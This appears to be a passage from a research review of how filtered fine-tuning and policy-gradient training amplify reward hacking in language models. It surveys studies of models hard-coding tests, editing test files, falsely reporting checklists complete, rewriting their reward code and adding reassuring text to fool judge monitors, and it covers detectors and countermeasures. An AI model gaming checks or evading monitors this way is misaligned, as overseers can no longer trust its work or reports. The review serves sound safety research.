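| Fine-tuning on human solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0%) |
| Human solutions, then expert iteration | 20.2% | 12.1% (4.6–19.6%) |

The lower end of each range counts only mistakes that both raters found, and the upper end counts those that either rater found. In one faulty solution, the model correctly worked out that a man uses six face masks a day, then wrote that there are "2 days in a day" and multiplied by two, which gave the right answer for two days.

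The ranges overlap, so the difference between the first two rows is uncertain. Uesato and colleagues did not rate the model's reasoning before expert iteration, so the result does not show whether filtering increased the share of faulty solutions or merely preserved it. They also did not test a policy-gradient version. When expert iteration started from the untuned model, they discarded the solutions from earlier rounds because many of them contained errors.

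Results in mathematics may understate the problem, because a wrong step there usually leads to a wrong answer. Uesato and colleagues expect checks on the final outcome to be less effective at producing sound reasoning in other domains, where undesirable behavior can help earn a high rating.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Policy gradients also preserve flawed successes. *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a 32-billion-parameter model to judge the reasoning behind correct answers to mathematics problems. The judge found flawed reasoning in 20 to 40% of the correct answers from three models. Flaws were most common on problems that the answering model seldom solved, as the formula h/(h + l) predicts when honest solutions are scarce.

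They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO. Its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of flawed solutions among its correct answers stayed around 30%. If flawed and sound solutions were two separate strategies, the drift toward common successes should have reduced this share. The same habits may produce both, so reinforcing one reinforces the other. Treating flawed successes as failures improved the model's final competition scores, although progress was slower at first.

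On hard problems, most solutions that reach the right answer can have unsound reasoning. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model with PPO, rewarding only correct final answers. Within 1,024 attempts, the model found the right answer to about 58% of the problems from AIME 2024, but a judge model accepted the reasoning of at least one solution for only 26.7%. For the other problems it answered correctly, the judge found flaws in every solution that reached the right answer. A pipeline that samples each problem until it gets a right answer would add a flawed solution for each of these problems to its training set.

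The "miracle steps" in the title are sudden jumps to the correct result after confused or invalid reasoning. Mang and colleagues suspect that the model partly recalls answers from its pretraining data. When they made it answer without reasoning, the correct answer was among its 64 most probable answers for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of those with other kinds of flawed success. Recall is a shortcut that works on many problems, so training could reinforce it as a general habit. A reward that also scored the reasoning reduced miracle steps from 175 to 50.

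Newer models appear to reach correct answers through flawed reasoning far less often, but the judges may be missing the flaws. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) found that one judge approved the reasoning behind 61.6% of correct answers from an older generation of models and 94.8% of those from current small models. They then made several deliberately damaged copies of each of 720 correct solutions and gave the originals and copies to three judges. The table shows how often each judge accepted the originals and three kinds of damaged copy.

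| Solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed in the middle | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Only the final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| The same wrong answer used throughout | 25% | 54% | 62% |

None of the judges reacted to a wrong number in the middle of a solution. The first two mostly checked whether the reasoning agreed with the final answer, so the high approval rate for newer models is weak evidence that their reasoning is sound. Judges can also be too strict, and Ding and colleagues found that many smaller judges object to trivial matters such as unsimplified fractions.

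Some shortcuts contain no mistakes. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) gives the example of a science problem meant to test mathematical analysis, which a model can solve by bisection, repeatedly halving an interval that contains the answer. Every step is valid, but the model has not done the intended analysis. On a sample of 300 solutions, judges from Google and Anthropic each flagged about 26% as shortcuts of this kind, while one from OpenAI flagged 46%. A checker that looked for errors step by step did poorly at distinguishing these shortcuts from honest solutions, passing 15% of the shortcuts and objecting to 53% of the honest solutions.

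## Experiments on reward hacking in filtered and policy-gradient training

Experiments show that both filtered and policy-gradient training can turn an uncommon exploit into a model's usual behavior. But no published study appears to have run both on the same flawed task, starting from a known exploit rate, so it is unclear which one amplifies a rare exploit more.

### Expert iteration on tasks that reward exploits

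In 2024, researchers used expert iteration to train OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on multiple-choice tasks that rewarded the wrong behavior, such as telling people what they already believed. In each of 15 rounds, the model answered every prompt five times, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring answers to 400 prompts. They then tested it on four kinds of tasks not in the training data.

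The model exploited these new tasks 2.6 times as often as before training. The largest increase, 19 percentage points, was on a task much like the date example, where the model had to choose between a sound program that failed one mistaken test and a set of if-statements that passed every test. The smallest increase, one percentage point, was on a task where the model acted as an email assistant and could hide a message accusing it of wrongdoing.

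The exploits in training were not rare, because each was one of a few listed answers. If a model picks an option in 20% of its attempts, that option will appear at least once in five attempts 67% of the time. An exploit with a probability of 1 in 2,000 would appear only 0.25% of the time. The experiment showed that expert iteration can spread a habit of reward hacking to new tasks, but it did not test whether a rare accident can start one. It also did not test policy-gradient training.

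McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, studied a rare exploit. They asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, whether every item on a checklist was complete. Some items were not, but the model earned the reward only by claiming that they all were. It never did so in 10,240 separate attempts, so the exploit probably occurred less than once per 3,400 attempts on average (the 95% confidence limit).

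They then showed the model its reward after each failed attempt, asked it to reflect and let it try again. With reflection, it found the exploit in 2% of 512 sequences of attempts. Larger models went from almost never using the exploit to using it in as many as 97% of sequences. Like STaR's hints, reflection changes the prompt to obtain successes that ordinary sampling would almost never produce.

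McKee-Reid and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on four tasks in turn to see what training on such successes does. The tasks were adapted from *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* by Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024). For each task, they sampled from the latest model and fine-tuned it on the successes, stopping the run if there were fewer than ten. One version of the experiment used single attempts, and the other allowed up to five attempts with reflection. Both had the same budget of output tokens. The table shows how many successes each of the three runs collected.

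| Task | Single attempts (runs 1, 2, 3) | With reflection (runs 1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with a user's philosophical views | 336, 310, 282 | 91, 81, 71 |
| Overrating a user's bad poems | 20, 10, 59 | 70, 56, 35 |
| Checklist, first version | too few, too few, 19 | 12, 45, 5 |
| Checklist, second version | –, –, 342 | 78, 144, – |

A fifth task, used only for testing, let the model rewrite the code that computes its own reward. None of the models trained on single attempts did this. With reflection, the model did so in two of the three runs, but rarely.

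In the third run with single attempts, filtered fine-tuning quickly amplified an exploit. After training on the first two tasks, the model produced 19 successes on the first checklist task, or one for every 79,000 tokens. After five epochs on those 19 examples, it produced 342 successes on the second checklist task, or one for every 290 tokens. The two tasks differ only in how the checklist file looks, so the model was using much the same exploit about 270 times as often per token.

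McKee-Reid and colleagues caution that every training example was an exploit, because no honest answer could earn the reward. In a realistic dataset, exploits would probably be a small fraction of the examples, and honest examples might counteract them. The experiment was also small, used a single model and did not include policy-gradient training.

### Exploits mixed with honest examples

Khalifa and colleagues tested a more realistic mixture. Their filtered dataset of arithmetic puzzles solved by o4-mini contained nearly 190 exploits among 15,599 answers (about 1.2%). They fine-tuned small open-weight models on it for five epochs and then trained them with GRPO on 4,000 new puzzles. The reward still came from a test the model could edit.

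Fine-tuning alone left the exploit rate near zero. GRPO then made the exploit common in several models, starting within the first 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct eventually exploited the test in 85% of its answers under ordinary sampling, and in 96% when it always chose the most likely token. Khalifa and colleagues then removed the roughly 190 exploits from the dataset, fine-tuned the same model on the rest and repeated the GRPO training. The exploit rate stayed near zero throughout, so the outcome depended on those examples.

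In this experiment, the filtered data introduced the exploit and the policy gradient amplified it. This matters for developers who use the two methods in sequence, as in several of the pipelines described earlier. However, the examples came from a different model, and Khalifa and colleagues did not try further rounds of filtering in place of GRPO, so their result does not show how far expert iteration would have spread the exploit.

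The examples also seem to have determined which exploit the model learned. After fine-tuning and GRPO, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated almost exclusively by editing the test file. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to cheat through GRPO alone, always changed the puzzle's target number to match an expression it could compute. The two models differ in size as well as training, so the comparison is only suggestive.

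The models also cheated on tasks other than the puzzles. Khalifa and colleagues gave them Python problems from HumanEval and showed them up to three tests for each. A judge model then checked the solutions that passed those tests for cheating, such as copying expected outputs into the program. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share of cheating solutions rose from 3% before training to 38% after GRPO. For Qwen3-8B, it was still 3% after fine-tuning but reached 17% after GRPO. Training had never rewarded the models for copying expected outputs, so they seem to have learned a general preference for exploits, like the preference shared across prompts in the earlier model of memorization.

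Khalifa and colleagues tested how much the share of exploits matters by building datasets of 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were exploits. The table gives approximate exploit rates late in GRPO training. Its first row comes from the full dataset.

| Model | Exploits in the fine-tuning data | Exploit rate with GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | About 190 of 15,599 (1.2%) | Below 20% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 100 of 2,000 (5%) | 80% |
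| Qwen2.5-3B | 100 of 2,000 (5%) | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 200 or 400 of 2,000 (10 or 20%) | 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 100 of 2,000 (5%) | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 200 or 400 of 2,000 (10 or 20%) | 45–52% |

For Llama-3.2-3B, 100 exploits in a small dataset had a much larger effect than 190 in a large one. This suggests that the share of exploits matters more than their number, perhaps because honest examples counteract the exploits. The larger dataset also gave the model more practice at solving the puzzles, which could also explain the difference. Khalifa and colleagues contrast their finding with work by Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) on deliberately poisoned training data, where the number of poisoned examples needed was nearly constant regardless of dataset size.

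There is no single safe share, because models differ widely. Llama-3.1-8B almost never exploited the test after training on the full dataset, while Qwen models of similar size did so most of the time. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, likewise found that OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models generalize reward hacking from training examples more readily than Qwen 3 models.

*School of Reward Hacks* by Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) is often cited as evidence that harmless exploits generalize. They fine-tuned models on many low-stakes exploits, and the models then exploited new tasks and sometimes behaved harmfully in unrelated ways. But exploits made up most of their examples, so the result is little evidence of what happens when exploits are rare. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) used Khalifa and colleagues' puzzles with an exploit share of 10%, mainly to test a defense.

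### How common an exploit must be for GRPO to spread it

Policy gradients can also amplify exploits that no training example demonstrated. Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight models with GRPO alone. Two learned to exploit the test, one of them in about 60% of its answers. The other six got better at the puzzles.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* measured more precisely how common an exploit has to be. The researchers planted the stock phrases that fooled judge models through one round of filtered fine-tuning, replacing some of the model's own correct answers with the phrases. A phrase that made up 4% of the examples then appeared in about 4% of the model's answers. This agrees with the earlier calculation that fine-tuning raises the exploit rate only to the exploit's share of the data.

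GRPO raised the rates of some of these phrases much more. The researchers counted a phrase as spreading if its rate among test answers rose by at least five percentage points and stayed there at the next test. In the 24 main runs, phrases planted at 0.3% spread in none of 112 cases, those planted at 1.2% in two of 112, and those planted at 4% in seven of 112. In six later runs with only two planted phrases each, a phrase planted at about 2% spread every time. None spread in runs without planting, where the model had originally produced such phrases about once in 9,200 answers.

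The best predictor of which phrase would spread first was how often it earned a reward. The researchers call this the phrase's exposure and calculate it by multiplying the number of answers per step, the phrase's share of those answers, and the judge's chance of accepting it. A phrase spread in 12 of the main and held-out runs, and in each of these the first phrase to spread had the highest exposure. Phrases collected between 234 and 804 rewards before they spread.

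The lowest exposure at which a phrase spread in these runs was 1.92 rewards per step. With 256 answers per step, that is 0.75% of all answers, 15 times the exploit rate in the date task. An exploit as rare as the one in the date task would therefore probably not have spread within 300 steps. The 1.2% share in Khalifa and colleagues' data is above this level, which may explain why GRPO amplified the exploit quickly in several of their models. Different models and longer runs could have different thresholds.

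The phrases spread only on hard prompts, while exposures as high as 9.4 had no effect on easy ones. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of answers to hard prompts and about 65% of answers to easy ones. GRPO therefore gave each accepted phrase about 2.6 times as much advantage on the hard prompts. Honest successes were also rarer on those prompts, so the phrases faced less competition from them.

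Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, found that an exploit's initial frequency poorly predicts when it will take over. They ran GRPO 325 times on programming problems with flawed checks, using models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. In each run, they recorded the first step at which at least half of the answers were exploits. Some models with a higher initial exploit rate took longer to reach that point than models with a lower one. This does not contradict the findings about stock phrases, because those compared exploits competing within one run, while Deng and colleagues compared different models and training setups.

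One of their checks had the same flaw as the date task. At first, most of the programs that passed only the visible tests were ordinary mistakes, and clear hard-coding of the expected outputs was much rarer. Yet hard-coding eventually dominated training, whereas a drift toward common successes would have favored the ordinary mistakes. Hard-coding may have spread because it passes more reliably or because the habit carries over from one problem to another.

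The training setup also affected how soon the exploit took over. Drawing more answers per prompt could make the takeover happen earlier, probably because the model found the exploit sooner. Starting with easy problems also led to an earlier takeover than many other orderings. Deng and colleagues suggest that this ordering leaves the hard problems for later, when few honest successes remain to compete with the exploit.

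The theory in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* helps explain why a rare exploit does not always spread. Let **a**, **b** and **c** be the gradients of the log-probability that an answer is an exploit, an honest success or a failure, and let q be the exploit share. Following the exact REINFORCE gradient, the log-odds of exploits to honest successes change at the rate

p(1 − p) × [(**a** − **b**)·(**b** − **c**) + q|**a** − **b**|²].

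The second term in the brackets is the exploit's own contribution. It is never negative, but it is proportional to the exploit share, which is only 0.17% in the date task. For a rare exploit, the first term therefore usually determines the outcome. It is positive if the changes that make honest successes more likely relative to failures also make exploits more likely relative to honest successes, and negative if those changes make exploits less likely relative to honest successes. In simulations of a simple choice problem, performance on the true task fell throughout when the exploit share started at 50%, rose and then fell when it started at 30%, and kept rising when it started at 10%.

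The first step of filtered fine-tuning on a pooled set of fresh successes is in the same direction as a REINFORCE update, so the same condition applies to it.

### Comparing released models

A benchmark of released models suggests that reinforcement learning is associated with more reward hacking. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models long tasks in which they could run code and edit files. Each task had an honest solution but also allowed shortcuts, such as reading the grader's files or making up intermediate results. Two of the models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, share an architecture and pretraining. V3's later training was mainly supervised fine-tuning, while R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

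| Tasks | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Standard tasks | 0.6% (0.1–2.6%) | 13.9% (10.0–18.5%) |
| Harder versions | 3.9% | 22.3% |

The figures are exploit rates, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses. The gap was 12 to 15 percentage points in all four groups of standard tasks. Among models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, those that relied more on reinforcement learning for reasoning also had higher rates. For example, the rate was 0.9% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 11.8% for its reasoning model o3.

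Thaman describes the DeepSeek comparison as observational because the two models differ in all of their later training, so any of several differences could explain the gap. Supervised fine-tuning might have taught V3 to follow instructions more carefully, or R1-Zero might have spent longer looking for shortcuts. Reinforcement learning might also have rewarded exploits directly, but the benchmark does not measure how often either model exploited the checks used in its own training.

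The comparison provides even less evidence about filtering. Supervised fine-tuning can use answers written by people or by other models, so V3's low rate does not show what repeated training on its own filtered successes would have done. The benchmark also does not include the pretrained model that both started from, so the initial exploit rate is unknown.

### The missing comparison

The closest existing experiment is by Chaudhry, who ran GRPO and filtered fine-tuning on the same problems with the same check. On two of the three sets of training problems, each method also used 19,200 sampled answers. But the check compared each answer with a number computed by a program, so there was no obvious exploit to learn.

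Its results still suggest looking for a difference on hard problems. On the hardest third of the test problems, the original model solved 29%, the models trained on one round of filtered answers solved 23 to 30%, and the GRPO models solved 41 to 58%. One reason may be that hard problems supplied only 595 of the 7,961 filtered answers in the mixed-difficulty set. If the check had been flawed, GRPO might also have learned more exploits on hard problems, because it learned more from them. Capping the number of filtered answers per prompt could narrow both differences.

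A direct test would need a task with a flawed check and a reliable way to recognize exploits. Khalifa and colleagues' puzzles meet both requirements, since a program can compare each expression with the original puzzle. Researchers could plant the exploit by fine-tuning, as in the stock-phrase experiment, to produce starting models with exploit rates of 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. Measuring the lowest rate to within about 20% would take roughly 250,000 answers.

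Each starting model would then go through several kinds of training that differ in one respect at a time:

| Comparison | Difference it would isolate |
|---|---|
| REINFORCE and MaxRL | Extra weight on rare successes |
| MaxRL and filtered fine-tuning with fresh samples at every step | Learning from failures |
| Filtered fine-tuning with fresh samples and with a fixed dataset | Reuse of old successes |
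| One round of filtered fine-tuning and several | Repeated selection |

A fair comparison would give each method the same number of sampled answers and measure exploit rates at equal levels of honest success. Otherwise, a method could appear safer only because it had learned less. If the worry about filtering is right, training on the fixed dataset should produce more exploits than training on fresh samples, especially when the exploit starts out rare.

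Average exploit rates would not be enough, because a rare exploit may take over in a few runs and vanish in the rest. Deng and colleagues found large differences even between runs with identical settings. When they used the median takeover time of five runs to predict the median of five others, the typical error was 24%. Researchers would need about 90 runs of each method to distinguish one in which the exploit takes over in 15% of runs from one in which it takes over in 3%.

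A more sensitive experiment could follow a single exploit. Researchers would add one exploit that the model had written to a filtered dataset and to one batch of a policy-gradient run, then compare each run with an identical run that used an honest solution instead. After training, they could measure how much the log-probability of similar exploits had changed on other prompts, even if the model never produced one. This would directly test whether an exploit sampled once has a more lasting effect in filtered training than in policy-gradient training. The log-probability of a few fixed texts is only a rough guide to the total exploit rate, so this experiment would complement the larger comparison rather than replace it.

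The compute required would be manageable. A typical GRPO run in the stock-phrase experiment took 4.8 hours on one GPU. At that rate, 90 runs of each of two methods would take about 860 GPU-hours, less than a tenth of the roughly 9,000 that Deng and colleagues used for their 325 runs.

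## Checking and reweighting the selected answers before training

Developers can read and search a filtered dataset, and delete or reweight individual answers, before training the model on it. This is the main reply to the worry about rare exploits, but it only helps if the developers can find the exploits. A policy-gradient run trains on each batch soon after sampling it, so its checks have to be automatic and keep working as the model changes.

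### What a random check can catch

If exploits make up 0.1% of a large dataset, the chance that 1,000 randomly chosen examples include none is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, a reviewer must read roughly 3/p randomly chosen examples, where p is the exploit share. Here that is about 3,000 examples.

| Exploit share | Chance that 1,000 random examples include no exploit | Examples to read for a 95% chance of seeing one |
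|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 37% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 90% | 30,000 |

At two minutes per program, reading 3,000 programs takes 100 hours.

A random check of the selected answers is mainly useful for showing reviewers what to look for, since a small sample usually misses most of the exploits. In the earlier coding example, with 20 exploits among 12,020 successes, a reviewer who checks 1,000 programs at random has an 82% chance of finding at least one exploit, but on average finds fewer than two of the 20. A reviewer who finds a program that special-cases the tests can then search all 12,020 for if-statements containing the test inputs.

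### Starting with the hardest prompts

A reviewer can find rare exploits much faster by starting with prompts that the model seldom solves. As shown earlier, exploits make up one in 601 successes on the date task, but they would make up one in 11 if the model solved the task honestly only 0.5% of the time. Finding the pass rates takes no extra work, since the pipeline has already scored the failures.

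In the example with 10,000 prompts, keeping one success per prompt gives a dataset with about eight exploits among 9,000 examples. About six of those exploits are the only success in 64 attempts at their prompt, which is true of almost none of the honest answers. Reading those six would catch most of the exploits, while reading 1,000 examples at random would catch about one. Real datasets also contain honest solutions that are the only success at their prompt, so the reviewer would have to read more.

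This check misses exploits that pass often, such as those on tasks with wrong tests, but those exploits are usually common enough for a random check to find. Rare exploits on easy prompts are the hardest to find, and they make up 58 of the 64 exploits when the developers keep every success.

Developers can also reduce the weight of successes on hard prompts without reading the answers. In the same example, multiplying each answer's weight by the number of successes on its prompt lowers the exploit share from 0.09% to 0.02%. Importance weighting, as described earlier, would not do this. However, an honest solution that is the only success on a hard prompt then counts only about 1/32 as much as a solution to an easy one, which is the imbalance that quotas are meant to prevent.

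### Removing flagged exploits

Suppose an automatic detector catches 90% of exploits but also flags 5% of honest solutions. Among the 12,020 programs, it would flag 18 of the 20 exploits and 600 of the 12,000 honest programs. Deleting everything it flags would still make sense, because only two exploits would remain and the model could easily replace the lost honest programs.

On the harder version of the task, where one success in 11 is an exploit, about 64% of the flagged answers would be exploits. But each honest solution lost there would take 200 attempts to replace, compared with about three for the ordinary date task. Deleting every success on such prompts without using a detector would discard ten honest solutions for each exploit. It therefore makes sense to have people review the flagged answers on hard prompts and to delete flagged answers on other prompts automatically.

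Khalifa and colleagues used an exact detector to delete every exploit from their puzzle dataset, which prevented reward hacking in later GRPO training. The resulting model solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly, the highest rate of any measure they tried. Telling the model not to modify the tests also suppressed the exploit, but honest success settled near 40% with mild wording and fell to zero with strict wording. They recommend filtering the data where a one-time exact check is feasible and otherwise penalizing tampering during reinforcement learning.

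Most detectors are far from exact. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) studied exploits that do not show in the text of an answer. They hid the correct answer in the prompt, for example as the ID of a math problem, so that a model could copy it and write plausible reasoning around it. Their detector computes the gradient that each answer would produce in training, compresses it, and sorts the results into two clusters. A reviewer, here a strong language model, reads the 16 answers closest to each cluster's center and labels the cluster.

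The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, stopped before exploits became dominant, and fine-tuned it on its own correct answers, filtered in different ways. The table shows true accuracy, which counts an answer only if it stays correct when the hint is wrong. TRACE is an earlier detector that cuts the reasoning short and checks whether the model can already give the rewarded answer.

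| Training | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30.5% | 19.6% |
| Fine-tuning on a random selection of correct answers | 32.0% | 15.9% |
| Fine-tuning on answers selected with TRACE | 35.0% | 15.4% |
| Fine-tuning on answers selected with gradient fingerprints | 37.1% | 23.3% |
| Continued reinforcement learning with hints | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| Reinforcement learning without hints | 48.4% | 36.5% |

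On the coding tasks, fine-tuning on poorly filtered answers made the model worse. Even the best filter missed many exploits. Of the mathematics answers it kept, 12% failed the test with a wrong hint, compared with 29% of those TRACE kept.

The method would probably miss very rare exploits. Its clustering tends to produce groups of similar size, so its accuracy dropped once more than 90% of answers were exploits, and an exploit share of 0.1% is even more lopsided.

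In the same table, continued reinforcement learning nearly eliminated the model's true accuracy on mathematics, while one round of filtered fine-tuning without a detector slightly improved it. This comparison is rough because the two may have involved very different amounts of training. Exploits were also already common at the starting point.

### Honest answers that still teach reward hacking

Deleting every exploit may not be enough if the remaining answers come from a prompt that encouraged exploits. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) describes an experiment with coding problems that each included one wrong test, so only a special-cased program could pass every test. The researchers used a system prompt to instruct GPT-4o mini to pass the tests even if it had to special-case them, and 28% of its answers did so. They sampled ten answers per problem, selected honest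 ones and removed any remaining exploits, including two or three that a judge model had missed. They fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on the remaining 146 examples without the system prompt.

The model special-cased the tests more often than before on new problems of the same kind. The likely reason is that fine-tuning reinforced the reasoning the model had written before each honest program, along with the program itself. The model mentioned the tests in half of these reasoning passages and said it intended to pass them in 32%. In some cases it considered working around a wrong test and then decided against it.

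When the researchers kept the system prompt in the training data, the exploit rate fell. Ordinary filtered pipelines resemble this case because they sample and train with the same prompt. The risk is greater when developers use a special prompt to obtain successes and then remove it, as STaR does with its hints. The experiment was small and covered only one kind of task, and the researchers did not test training on the programs without the reasoning.

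The same data raised the exploit rate of GPT-4o but lowered that of GPT-4.1, which started out exploiting the tests often. In every model tested, removing the system prompt led to more exploits than keeping it.

### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting changes the prompts in the opposite direction. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues left exploits in the training data but added an instruction to each prompt asking for the exploit, such as a request for code that works only on the given test. They expected the model to learn to exploit tests only when asked. After training, they went back to ordinary prompts.

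In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on Python solutions that all hard-coded the expected output. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the model solved more problems correctly after training than before, even though the training data contained no honest solutions. It could still learn Python syntax and how to follow instructions from the exploits. Unrelated instructions, such as a request for lowercase letters, worked much worse.

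This method suits filtered data because developers can edit the prompts after sampling without knowing which answers are exploits, so they lose no rare honest solutions. Wichers and colleagues found no significant loss of performance when they added the instructions to datasets without the unwanted behavior, although in one case the model became worse at following instructions.

But they tested reward-hacking data in which half or all of the answers were exploits. If 99.9% of the answers are honest, nearly every example shows the model ignoring the added instruction. The model might learn to disregard the instruction, which would then protect less against the few exploits. Developers could avoid this by keeping the answers that a detector flags and adding the instruction only to those.

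The method also requires developers to know what kind of exploit to describe, and small changes in wording can matter. In an experiment on excessive agreement with users, changing "Behave as if" to "Respond as if" made one prompt much less effective. Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing the instruction that most strongly elicits the behavior before training. How strongly an instruction did so predicted its success moderately to strongly in four of five cases. In two of six models, inoculation made the model more likely to misbehave when asked to. Preliminary results suggest that the protection weakens with longer training.

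Inoculation may limit other harm even when the model learns the exploit. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), models that learned reward hacking with inoculation prompts had misalignment scores close to those of models that never learned it.

### Similar measures in reinforcement learning

*Steering RL Training*, a benchmark from late 2025, tested similar measures during GRPO training. Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, worked on LeetCode programming problems and could earn the reward by redefining the function that ran the tests. Before training, it exploited the tests or tried to in 0.09% of its answers. Without countermeasures, the exploit became dominant within about 80 to 100 steps in every run, and the trained models used it 79% of the time.

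This exploit was nearly as rare as the one in the date task. With 256 answers per step, at first only about one batch in five would have included it. It spread from a much lower starting rate than the stock phrases in the previous section, perhaps because it always passed while honest attempts usually failed.

The researchers compared two uses of a monitor that flags exploits. A penalty lowers the reward of a flagged answer, while screening drops the answer from the update, much like deleting it from a dataset. With an exact monitor, penalties brought the exploit rate to about zero and screening to 0.9%. Screening did slightly worse because the model also redefined the test function in some programs that were correct anyway. These programs passed the screen, and training on them reinforced the habit, much as the suspicious reasoning did in the experiment with honest answers.

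With imperfect monitors, the results varied between the three runs of each setup. Most runs ended with either hardly any exploits or exploit rates of 40 to 60%. Penalties from a monitor with 90% accuracy gave an average exploit rate of 15%, but only because the exploit became common in one run. A probe, which reads the model's internal activations, was only 80% accurate but prevented the exploit in all three penalty runs. Across all monitors, the exploit rate ended above 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run. Less accurate monitors also reduced coding performance because they removed or penalized more honest answers. Inoculation prompting worked in some runs and failed almost completely in others.

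In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) followed up with ten runs per setup, this time training the probe on data from other tasks. Most runs with a probe or judge penalty still ended in reward hacking. Simulated monitors with random errors did as well or better at the same or lower accuracy, because the model could not learn to exploit those errors. The trained model learned to evade a judge model by adding reassuring explanations, which appeared after the code in 29% of its exploits, compared with 5% without a judge. Even without a monitor, using easier problems reduced the share of runs that ended in reward hacking from 100% to 60%.

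A detector for a fixed dataset avoids this problem in the first round, because the model wrote its answers before the detector could influence it. But in later rounds, exploits the detector misses enter the training data and could become more common. Switching to a new detector each round might help only partly. Wong and colleagues found that when a model learned to fool one judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges fell by 30 to 34%.

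Developers can also try to delay reward hacking by changing the training setup. Deng and colleagues used data from a few small runs to simulate how exploits spread, then used the simulator to choose the order of training problems. Models trained in that order went nearly twice as long before exploits became dominant.

### Estimating exploit rates too low to observe

If an exploit has a probability of one in a million, developers would need about three million samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. EleutherAI tried to estimate such probabilities from far fewer samples with importance sampling, which draws from a second distribution q that produces exploits often. Each exploit is weighted by π(y)/q(y), the same correction as in importance-weighted fine-tuning, and every other sample counts as zero. The average over all samples estimates h.

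In EleutherAI's version, q supplies only the first few words of the model's reasoning, and the model completes the answer. Suppose the model would write a certain opening once in 100,000 attempts and then exploits the check 20% of the time. That opening alone contributes two in a million to h, and a few dozen completions are enough to estimate that contribution. To find such openings, EleutherAI fine-tuned a copy of the model on exploits without reasoning, then had the copy write reasoning.

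The method was tested on GPT-OSS-20b while the model was being fine-tuned on coding exploits. At the first checkpoint, the estimated exploit rate was three in a billion, but direct sampling gave 2.9 in 10,000, about 100,000 times as high. A developer relying on the estimate would have expected almost no exploits in 40,000 samples, but the directly sampled rate implied about 12. The estimates improved later, but by then exploits were common enough to count directly.

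The method missed most early exploits because the model did not arrive at them through reasoning. At the third checkpoint, the model's reasoning contained no words such as "cheat" or "bypass" in 62.5% of exploits, and the researchers say these early exploits looked accidental. Searching a filtered dataset for such words would miss the same exploits.

The trend in the estimates was more informative than their level. Over the first few checkpoints, the trend perfectly separated six cases where the exploit rate later exceeded 10% from ten where it did not. But this was an easy test, since most of the ten came from models that had not trained on exploits. The method also requires examples of the exploit in advance, so developers cannot use it to predict kinds of exploits they have not thought of.
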